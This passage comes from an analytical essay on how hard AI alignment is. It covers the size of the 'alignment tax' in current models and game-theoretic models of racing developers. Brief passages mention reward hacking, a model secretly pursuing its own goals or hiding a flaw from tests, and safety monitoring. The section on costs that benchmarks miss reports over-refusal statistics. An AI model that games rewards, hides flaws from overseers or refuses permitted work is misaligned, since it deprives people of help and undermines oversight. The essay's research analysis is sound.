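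Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the word "harder" to describe regulating AI between countries, which have no common authority to make or enforce rules. They quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Even if a weapon that waits for human approval were easy to build, a state could find it very hard to accept that limit when its rivals did not.

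### Safety that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that in most cases nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their example is phishing, where a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a harmful attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the attachment. The model could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. The best defences are therefore outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

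Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, so a general statement that excludes either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, since they say that aligning models is not useless and want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

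The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies "less strongly" to other failures such as accidents and reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking is much closer to misalignment than phishing is, because a model that writes a phishing email is doing what its user intends. If a model secretly pursued a goal of its own, a safer setting could reduce the harm it did but would not make it aligned. So the essay makes a good case about safety, but its argument has little bearing on how difficult alignment is.

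The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson make a broader claim in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They call the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and say that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They observe that large AI companies claim to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that deal with harm from current systems. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the critical questions they have in mind include how to hold these companies accountable and how to govern the technology.

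Someone who uses a technical definition of alignment can agree with Lazar and Nelson. If technical work isn't enough, society needs something else, but that leaves open whether to call it part of alignment. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they argue about safety and make no claim about how difficult alignment is.

Lazar's other reason for a sociotechnical approach bears more directly on the definition. At a Stanford workshop, he said that the best hope for setting goals such as "safety" is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Another speaker, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, argued that alignment research wrongly assumes a single set of human desires for AI to match. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) similarly argues that people have to deliberate and negotiate over safety criteria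 in the context where they use a system. If these arguments are right, we cannot say how hard it is to align a system until someone has decided whose wishes count and how reliably the system must follow them.

### Whether the tax has a size apart from social choices

Krueger said that he hates the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax will have an aligned system, when the developer might pay and still not know whether the system is safe. He was also unimpressed by reports of a negative tax, because they leave out much of what it takes to find out whether a system is safe. Keeping people in control of decisions, for example, slows a developer down. A company may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, whereas an AI system acting on its own results would need only milliseconds.

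His complaint leads to a stronger argument for the sociotechnical definition. The tax has no definite size until someone chooses how safe the aligned system must be, which unaligned system to compare it with, and which alignment methods to assume.

Suppose a firm tests several versions of a model on 100 tasks for its customers. The raw model, before any alignment work, completes 50. A version with just enough training to be useful completes 80. If the firm aligns this version to a lenient standard, which allows a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure each year, it completes 76. If the firm instead aligns it to a strict standard of 1 in 10,000, it completes 60 with today's methods, or 72 with a better method that researchers find two years later. These figures give four different alignment taxes.

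| Safety standard | Unaligned system for comparison | Methods | Performance tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Useful version (80) | Today's | 5% |
| Strict | Useful version (80) | Today's | 25% |
| Strict | Useful version (80) | In two years | 10% |
| Strict | Raw model (50) | Today's | −20% |

The firm could truthfully report any of these figures. The last is negative because the aligned model is still more useful than the raw one, even though the strict standard removes a quarter of the tasks from the best product the firm could have sold.

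Competition influences all three choices. A firm with a rival one month behind is more likely to settle for the lenient standard. Competition also affects which unaligned systems are worth comparing, since no firm can sell a raw model once its rivals offer models that follow instructions. Finally, it affects which methods exist. Critch and Krueger warn that teams in a race may divert resources away from safety, while Critch observes in a 2024 article that companies quickly adopt whatever makes a system do what users want. A competitive industry might therefore be better at making models useful than at checking whether they can be trusted.

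But we can state the three choices along with the tax. "The tax is 25% for the strict standard, compared with the useful version and using today's methods" remains true whichever standard the firm adopts. Social choices determine which of the possible taxes a developer faces, but each tax is a technical quantity. In the same way, a council decides how much traffic a bridge must carry, but engineers can estimate the price for each load. Cotton-Barratt similarly draws a separate curve for each level of acceptable risk.

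The argument is therefore a good objection to saying only that "the alignment tax is 5%". But it does not make adoption part of the tax, because the tax for meeting the strict standard is still 25% even if a firm ignores that standard.

A harder case is a method that includes an organisation. Human review of an AI system's actions works only if the reviewers have time to think and can stop the work when something looks wrong. Critch and Krueger cite two lines of research on hazardous technology with different conclusions. Under the theory of normal accidents, we should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that well-managed organisations can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident. If these studies are right, the same review procedure might be effective in one firm and nearly useless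 in another that is hurrying to release a product. Competition would then affect how well the method works, even though both firms have adopted it.

This case and the one about groups A and B are the best reasons to include social facts in an estimate of difficulty. Both show that we sometimes have to describe the people around an AI system before we can say which technical problem needs solving or how well a method solves it. They justify including those facts as stated assumptions, such as "with reviewers who can stop the work", but not the probability that a firm will hire such reviewers.

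### Objections to the wide boundary

A definition of alignment difficulty that includes adoption does not distinguish between a missing method and an unused one. Suppose there are two worlds in which the leading AI systems have a 30% chance of being aligned. In one, every developer would use a reliable method, but researchers have only a 30% chance of finding it. In the other, the method exists and reduces performance by 2%, but there is only a 30% chance that all the leading developers will use it. If difficulty is the chance that the systems end up unaligned, alignment is equally hard in both worlds. Yet improving the odds takes research in the first world, and rules in the second, or at least a reason for developers to accept the 2% loss. Someone who favours the wide definition could report the two probabilities separately, but then the combined one would add little.

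People already count incentives as part of the difficulty of other problems. Krueger compared AI with climate change, on which there has been a scientific consensus for roughly 40 years without an adequate response. Most people would call climate change a hard problem, and much of the difficulty is in getting countries and firms to act. It would be just as natural to say that competition makes it hard to get safely through the development of advanced AI. But that is a larger task than alignment, and it is clearer to give it a different name.

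Difficulty in the wide sense changes with every policy, so it is also a poor guide to choosing between policies. Suppose an official asks whether an agreement to slow AI development would be worthwhile if alignment is hard. Under the wide definition, the agreement would itself make alignment easier by reducing competition, so the official would have no fixed level of difficulty at which to compare the world with the agreement and the world without it. One could define difficulty under current policies only, but the official would still need a separate estimate of the technical problem to work out what the agreement would change.

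The wide definition can also lead people to count competition twice. A forecaster may hear that alignment is probably hard, not realise that this judgement already allows for firms cutting corners, and then raise their risk estimate again because firms are in a race.

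## How large is the alignment tax in current systems?

Researchers usually measure the performance tax by giving a model the same tests before and after alignment training. The results range from a drop of about two-thirds in a model's average score to a small gain. In most of these studies, alignment training means teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusing them is part of doing what the developer intends, but a model that refuses reliably could still have goals that conflict with the developer's.

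### The first measurements

Early results from Anthropic were encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried simple measures such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The benefits grew with model size, and the measures did not make large models perform worse. By 2022, Anthropic had begun training models on human feedback. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes its paper from that year, which found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) lost some capability, while larger ones gained.

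OpenAI had more mixed results with InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. According to Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into the alignment training.

Leike also roughly estimated the other two forms of the tax. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

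### Losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have shown much larger losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a model whose reasoning training had made it much better at mathematics and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. It then trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same short sentence saying that the model should not answer. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses.

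| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The performance tax is 49% of the original score with DirectRefusal and 11% with SafeChain. DirectRefusal removed more ability than the reasoning training had added. With SafeChain, however, the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions, so the two figures are for very different levels of safety.

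Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models with the same starting point. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by about 15 percentage points. SafeChain lowered the score of one model by one point and that of the other, LIMO, by eight. LIMO became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it is odd to call its lost points a tax on safety.

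Safety training with DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight H200 processors. It was also crude, because the data contained only harmful questions and no ordinary ones to maintain the model's performance on them. Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. However, they used only supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies example answers, and said that reinforcement learning might give different results.

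### Attempts to remove the loss

Several groups have since tried to make models just as safe with a smaller loss. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. Developers often take their examples of safe reasoning from another model or from people. Xie and colleagues had the model they wanted to align rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on those versions.

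Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, changed the training procedure instead. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and a step that improves safety may also damage another skill. The researchers used a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions of parameter change affect helpfulness and truthfulness. They then used orthogonal gradient projection to remove the part of each safety step that lay along those directions.

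Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar projection in *SAVeR²*, but only when a safety step would make reasoning worse. They also used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising harmful intent, producing nothing malicious, giving an answer consistent with the reasoning, and being useful. The table compares the three methods with more usual training, which for SAVeR² is reinforcement learning with a single safety reward.

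| Method | Model | Test | Before alignment | Usual training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten examples (DirectRefusal) | s1.1-7B | Average of four | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Gradient projection | Llama3.1-8B | Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | Average of five | 65.5 | 61.7 | 64.8 |
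| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B | Average of five | 73.3 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

All three methods recover a good part of the loss, and SAVeR² recovers nearly all of it on average. But the 7B model's coding score on LiveCodeBench still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The 14B model's average rose by half a point, but it would have fallen slightly without one extra correct answer on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. When Sun, Liu and colleagues applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

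Rewriting the examples worked less well on other data. When Xie and colleagues tried it on three safety datasets, the model still lost 9 to 16 points. They also limited every answer to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which may lower the scores of a model that reasons at length. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on one broad knowledge test, about half the score of an ordinary model of the same size.

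Gradient projection restored Qwen's ability to follow instructions, but the model scored 70.6% on MMLU, compared with 72.1% after the usual training and 73.5% before training. The method also replaces some of the performance tax with a development tax. In one comparison, projection lengthened training by about 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data, an older remedy, took over four hours.

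*Alignment Pretraining* tested a method that starts earlier, when a model first learns from a large collection of text. About 1% of the text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AI systems behave well. The finished models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, then had to choose between two actions in situations involving deception, shutdown or power. The added text reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most four points.

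This test is closer than a test of refusals to what Christiano means by alignment, although a model could choose the right action in a quiz and act differently on real tasks. The development tax is harder to judge. The researchers generated almost 15 million documents, and each training run took about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time. Any developer of such a model would need most of that time anyway. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model.

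None of this supports a single figure for the tax. Even in one small model, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that preference training had no meaningful effect on extracting information, slightly damaged output in a standard data format and severely damaged performance on a routing task. Without careful scoring, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that performance had collapsed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

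### Turning lost performance into computing costs

A loss of ten points on a test is hard to compare with a 10% increase in costs, which is why Leike preferred to express the performance tax as extra computing at run time. If a model generates *n* answers instead of one on a share *f* of its tasks and keeps the best, the tax is

tax = *f* × (*n* − 1).

This gives 100% for two answers on every task and 30% for four answers on a tenth of tasks, as before.

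Huang and colleagues found that s1.1-32B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 91.6% to 48.8% after DirectRefusal training. Suppose that the aligned model has a 48.8% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, and that a checker always recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one correct answer is about 87% in three attempts and 1 − 0.512⁴, or about 93%, in four. The model would therefore need four attempts instead of one to recover its original score, a tax of 300%.

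The true figure is probably higher. A model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, and if it refuses to reason about a problem, more attempts may not help. Outside mathematics and programming, it is also often hard to tell which answer is best. The conversion works well when a method makes a model slightly less reliable, but it gives no finite figure for an ability the model has lost completely.

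### A geometric definition

Measurements of the alignment tax so far depend on the training method. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a definition based on how the model represents safety and capability internally. A network's internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the state in that direction makes the model safer. Each capability also has a direction, and the capability directions together span the capability subspace.

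The alignment tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace. If *v* is a safety direction of length 1 and *P* is the projection, the rate is

τ = ‖*Pv*‖².

For a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, the tax rate is cos² α. It rises from 0 when the directions are at right angles, where a developer can improve safety without affecting the capability, to 1 when they lie along the same line, where any change in safety also changes the capability.

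Suppose the angle is 60 degrees. The cosine is 0.5, so the tax rate, which is the cosine squared, is 0.25. Alignment training can move the model's state only by a limited distance *B*, since a larger change would make it too different from the original. If the developer wants no change in the capability, the move must be at right angles to the capability direction. The greatest safety gain is then *B* × √(1 − 0.25), or about 87% of what the developer could get without that restriction.

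To get the remaining 13%, the developer has to move straight along the safety direction, which also changes the capability by half of *B*. This change improves the capability at 60 degrees but worsens it at 120 degrees, where the cosine is −0.5. The rate is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the cosine removes the minus sign.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at maximum safety |
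|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | None | +100% of *B* |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% of maximum | +50% of *B* |
| 90° | 0 | 100% of maximum | None |
| 120° | 0.25 | 87% of maximum | −50% of *B* |
| 180° | 1 | None | −100% of *B* |

A rate of 1 can therefore describe the best case or the worst. Young calls the situation at 0 degrees an unavoidable trade-off, although by the paper's own equation safety and capability rise together there. Young recognises elsewhere that improving a capability can also improve safety. Measuring the alignment tax requires the sign of the overlap as well as the rate. SAVeR² uses the sign to determine whether to correct a training step.

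Young also divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that does not. A network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap a little. If 100 capabilities are unrelated to safety, their accidental overlap contributes about 100/4,096, or 2.4%, to the rate in a model with 4,096 dimensions, but only 0.6% in one with 16,384. This part shrinks only if the number of such capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

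The other part of the tax comes from the tasks. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what the reader believes. If the overlap is in the skills, a larger model will have it too. Young suggests measuring the rate for each task in models of several sizes to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. That would help settle the disagreement over whether larger models will make the tax small, and Young expects each side to be right about some capabilities.

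This theory does not yet have measurements of its own. It assumes that safety and capability correspond to straight directions and that alignment changes the model only slightly. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer could move a model in the wrong direction with little loss of capability.

### The case for a negative tax

Alignment can make a model more useful. Leike reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that the leading AI companies all adopted human feedback, probably because it made their products better, regardless of their views on existential risk. It argues that the best outcome would be a method that makes AI safe and is so useful that nobody could compete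 without it.

If an alignment method with a negative tax exists, meaning one that improves performance, competition would help alignment. But some definitions rule out a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Sun, Liu and colleagues count any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero. Leike's definition allows a negative tax, which seems better because whether alignment reduces performance is an empirical question.

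The gain from human feedback is measured against a raw model, which nobody would now sell as an assistant. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that people who rate answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If a company asked them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less. On this view, the gain in usefulness comes from training for helpfulness, and training for harmlessness reduces it. The authors replied that refusals matter little compared with the improvement from the raw GPT-4 to the finished one. That may be true, but a company deciding whether to drop the safety training would compare the finished model with one trained only for helpfulness.

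Another commenter distinguished between the average effect of alignment work on usefulness and the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. Alignment work could make systems more useful on average even if the safe system is much harder to build, for example if human feedback improves today's assistants but does not make later systems safe. The authors agreed that a positive average effect does not imply that the extra difficulty is small. A third commenter added that a method that improves a model can still have a cost if the company could have improved the model more by spending the money elsewhere.

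### Costs that benchmarks miss

Most capability tests contain problems that no model should refuse, so they show little of how much wrongful refusals reduce a model's usefulness. In SAVeR², training raised the 7B model's refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% on harmless prompts from three test sets designed to reveal excessive caution. Adding training examples of harmless requests that only look dangerous lowered the rate to 22.3%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version without this correction, so the 0.7-point loss in the table above seems to belong to a model that refused almost half of these prompts. An ordinary user would see far fewer refusals, because these prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones.

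Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models with survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones. Many of the models could have given reasonable answers to questions they refused. When models refused a sensitive question, the answer they were internally inclined to give was on average closer to the human survey results than the answers they gave to other sensitive questions.

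Model size did not predict this excess of refusals. One Arabic-specialised model with 7 billion parameters had an excess of 37.6 points, while GPT-5 had almost none and gave the most accurate answers on sensitive subjects. The sensitive set contained only 29 questions, so these figures are weak evidence about refusals in general. Still, GPT-5's result suggests that much wrongful refusal is avoidable.

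Alignment can also make a model's answers less varied and its confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is right. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites studies that found both effects. A test that only counts correct answers will miss them, but they matter to a novelist who wants ten different plots or a doctor who needs to know how likely an answer is to be right.

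Some of the alignment tax also comes from how a developer operates the system. If a second model reads everything the first one writes and costs a tenth as much to run, monitoring adds 10% to the computing bill but leaves the first model's test scores unchanged. Someone also has to investigate the alarms, most of which may be false. Keeping a model's reasoning readable adds to the tax too, and Carlsmith includes this burden in the problem profile. Comparing a model's scores before and after safety training doesn't measure what monitoring or readable reasoning adds to the tax.

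### What current figures say about more capable systems

Most of the recent experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. Anthropic's early results and Young's theory give some reason to expect a smaller tax in larger models. But the early results come from fairly simple kinds of training, and nobody has established that the trend holds for methods that would keep a much more capable system under control.

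Refusing a harmful request is also an unusually easy behaviour to check. A person or another model can read the answer and see whether it contains instructions for making a weapon. But if an AI system designs a computer network that no engineer fully understands, a good test result may mean that the design is safe or that the system has hidden a flaw. A developer would have to pay for better ways of checking, such as examining the system's internal processes or having other AI systems look for flaws. We can infer almost nothing about the cost of this work from the cost of training a model to refuse.

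Leike made a similar point about delay. OpenAI cut its alignment process from nine months to three by reusing what it had already built, but he expected more capable models to eventually need different techniques. People who struggle to judge a model's work would need help from other AI systems, and the infrastructure for that was still in development when he wrote. The delay could therefore increase again, and it would if Cotton-Barratt is right that the safety tax peaks at a higher level of capability.

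High figures don't carry over easily either. Ten minutes of crude training on DirectRefusal halved a model's reasoning score, but within a year later methods recovered much of this kind of loss. Researchers could get better evidence by giving models work that their supervisors can't reliably check, applying the strongest available safeguards, and measuring how much useful work is lost. They could do this with today's systems by choosing supervisors who know less than the model and having experts make the final judgement. Repeating the test on several generations of models could show whether the tax rises or falls as the work becomes harder to check.

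## How does competition turn the tax into a risk?

A developer ahead of its rivals can do alignment work without losing its place, but only while its lead lasts. Suppose firm A is six months ahead of firm B, and their systems need twelve months of alignment work before release. If both firms do the work, A still releases six months before B. If B skips it, A can do all twelve months and release six months after B, or do six months and release at the same time as B. The delay tax is twelve months in every case, but whether A can do all the work and stay ahead depends on how much of it B does.

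In a later essay in the series that introduced his two profiles, Carlsmith calls this use of a lead "burning" it. A cautious developer can burn its lead without anyone else's agreement, but gains only as much time as it is ahead. If every developer hurries to build a lead to burn later, that time may be short. A developer that has used up its lead can also drop out of the race and do safety research that everyone can use, but the developers still racing will keep creating the risk.

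The example assumes that A stops improving its system while it works on alignment. The choice is less stark if A can do both at once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, half goes to capability research, and the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Halving that share slows capability research by only about 29%, because its pace depends on the square root of the computing used. By Gan's equations, a laboratory that moved half of its capability computing to safety research for the whole period would finish about four months late and keep part of a six-month lead.

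The laboratory could avoid even this delay by taking the computing from customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that this could lower the chance to 51% if customers gave up about 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the period. The 75% is an assumption, and the model has only one laboratory, with a 12-month limit on delay in place of a rival. With a real rival, some of those customers might leave. And if the alignment work consists of steps that must be done in order, like the serial time in Yudkowsky's proposition, extra computing won't shorten it much.

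### How cautious the winner will be

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Choosing a higher safety level therefore makes a team less likely to win, but the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

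A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If either team alone lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, so both teams have a reason to lower their safety.

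In general, when all teams choose the same safety level, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams, so it costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

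In our example *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that lowered its safety to 0.4 would have an expected payoff of 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would get 0.405 × 0.6 = 0.243. Both are less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Both teams choosing 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone. Each team wins half the time, as it would if both were fully safe, but its expected payoff is half as large.

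The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, with µ = 1 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes winning less important, so teams take fewer risks. Extra teams increase the danger in these cases. When no capabilities are known, the danger rises because each team is less likely to win, so its own lack of caution is less likely to matter.

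Information also increases the danger in this model, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, the second team could overtake it by cutting corners. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. This formalizes Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead and shows that the safety a lead allows depends on how badly the rival wants to win.

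The alignment tax in this model is the one point of score that a team gives up for full safety. If µ rises to 2, capabilities are more spread out and that point matters half as much. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 50% to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, and from 67% to 42% if both know all of them. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little about µ except favour kinds of AI in which teams gain little by skimping on safety. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity, for example by building trust or merging projects.

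### Computing prices and the number of firms

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms decide how much computing to buy as well as how to divide it. A firm that spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety gets

performance *p* = *BX*ₚ^β and safety *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ).

Here *s* is the odds that the firm does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm's spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with spending. The number θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large alignment tax.

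Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a firm with *s* = 4 doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to about 83%. If θ is 2, the chance falls to about 74%, because the harm from the extra performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety spending. For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on computing would therefore reduce the risk when θ is 2 and increase it when θ is 0.5.

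If a subsidy makes computing cheap enough for one firm, its rivals can hardly compete, and the firm is free to make disaster very unlikely. But a moderate subsidy can raise the risk. Even subsidizing a firm that takes safety more seriously can do so, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. These findings come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, so they are patterns, not proven results. The finding about very large subsidies also assumes that a firm with no serious rivals has no other reason to want more performance.

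*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical one. Extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work.

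A firm can have reason to race to build AGI at an expected loss if a rival will build it anyway. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to other firms, that a catastrophe is worth −2 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% whoever builds it. Building AGI alone is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to a firm, so it would rather nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, staying out is worth −1, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth −0.75. UChicago Harris suggests that this may help explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. Common rules would reduce the pressure on all of them.

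### When cheaper safety leads to more capability

A method that makes AI safer doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because developers may use it to build more capable systems than they would otherwise have dared to. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

It can happen even with a single developer. In the following invented example, *C* is the capability the developer chooses and *S* is the amount of safety knowledge available. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − *C*/*S*. The developer values life without advanced AI at 4, each unit of capability at 1 more, and a catastrophe at 0, so it tries to maximise

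(4 + *C*) × (1 − *C*/*S*).

If *S* is 10, the developer's best choice is a capability of 3, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If researchers then doubled *S* to 20 and the developer stayed at 3, the chance would fall to 15%. But the developer's best choice is now 8, which raises the chance to 40%.

The effect is this strong only because each unit of capability is worth as much as the last. If capability above 5 had no value, the developer would stop there and the chance of catastrophe would be 25%, which is lower than before the improvement. The example shows that safety research can backfire, but not how often this happens with AI. Rivals would give the developer another reason to prefer capability.

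Alignment is easier in this example when *S* is 20, because any given level of capability is safer. But if we measured difficulty by the final chance of catastrophe, we would have to say the researchers had made alignment harder.

### Two countries with the same risks

People often describe the race between countries as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from that game to model the United States and China. Carlsmith thinks this framing can make the situation seem harder than it is. In his example, a country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, but only 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has a strong reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40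 percentage points to the risk, and the country may well prefer to wait.

To work out when it would, we have to put values on the outcomes. The values here are only an illustration and are not Carlsmith's. Suppose that each country values a world order led by itself at 1, one led by its rival at *v*, which is at most 1, and extinction at 0. If both hold back, the result is worth 0.9 times the average of 1 and *v*. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. We also assume that the rival sees everything the same way with the roles reversed, so each country thinks the other's AI is more dangerous. The expected values for a country are then:

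- Both hold back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45*v*
- Only this country rushes: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Only the rival rushes: 0.4*v*
- Both rush: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4*v* = 0.25 + 0.2*v*

If its rival rushes, a country does better by rushing too whenever 0.25 + 0.2*v* is greater than 0.4*v*, which is true for any *v* below 1.25. Since *v* is at most 1, both countries rushing is always an equilibrium.

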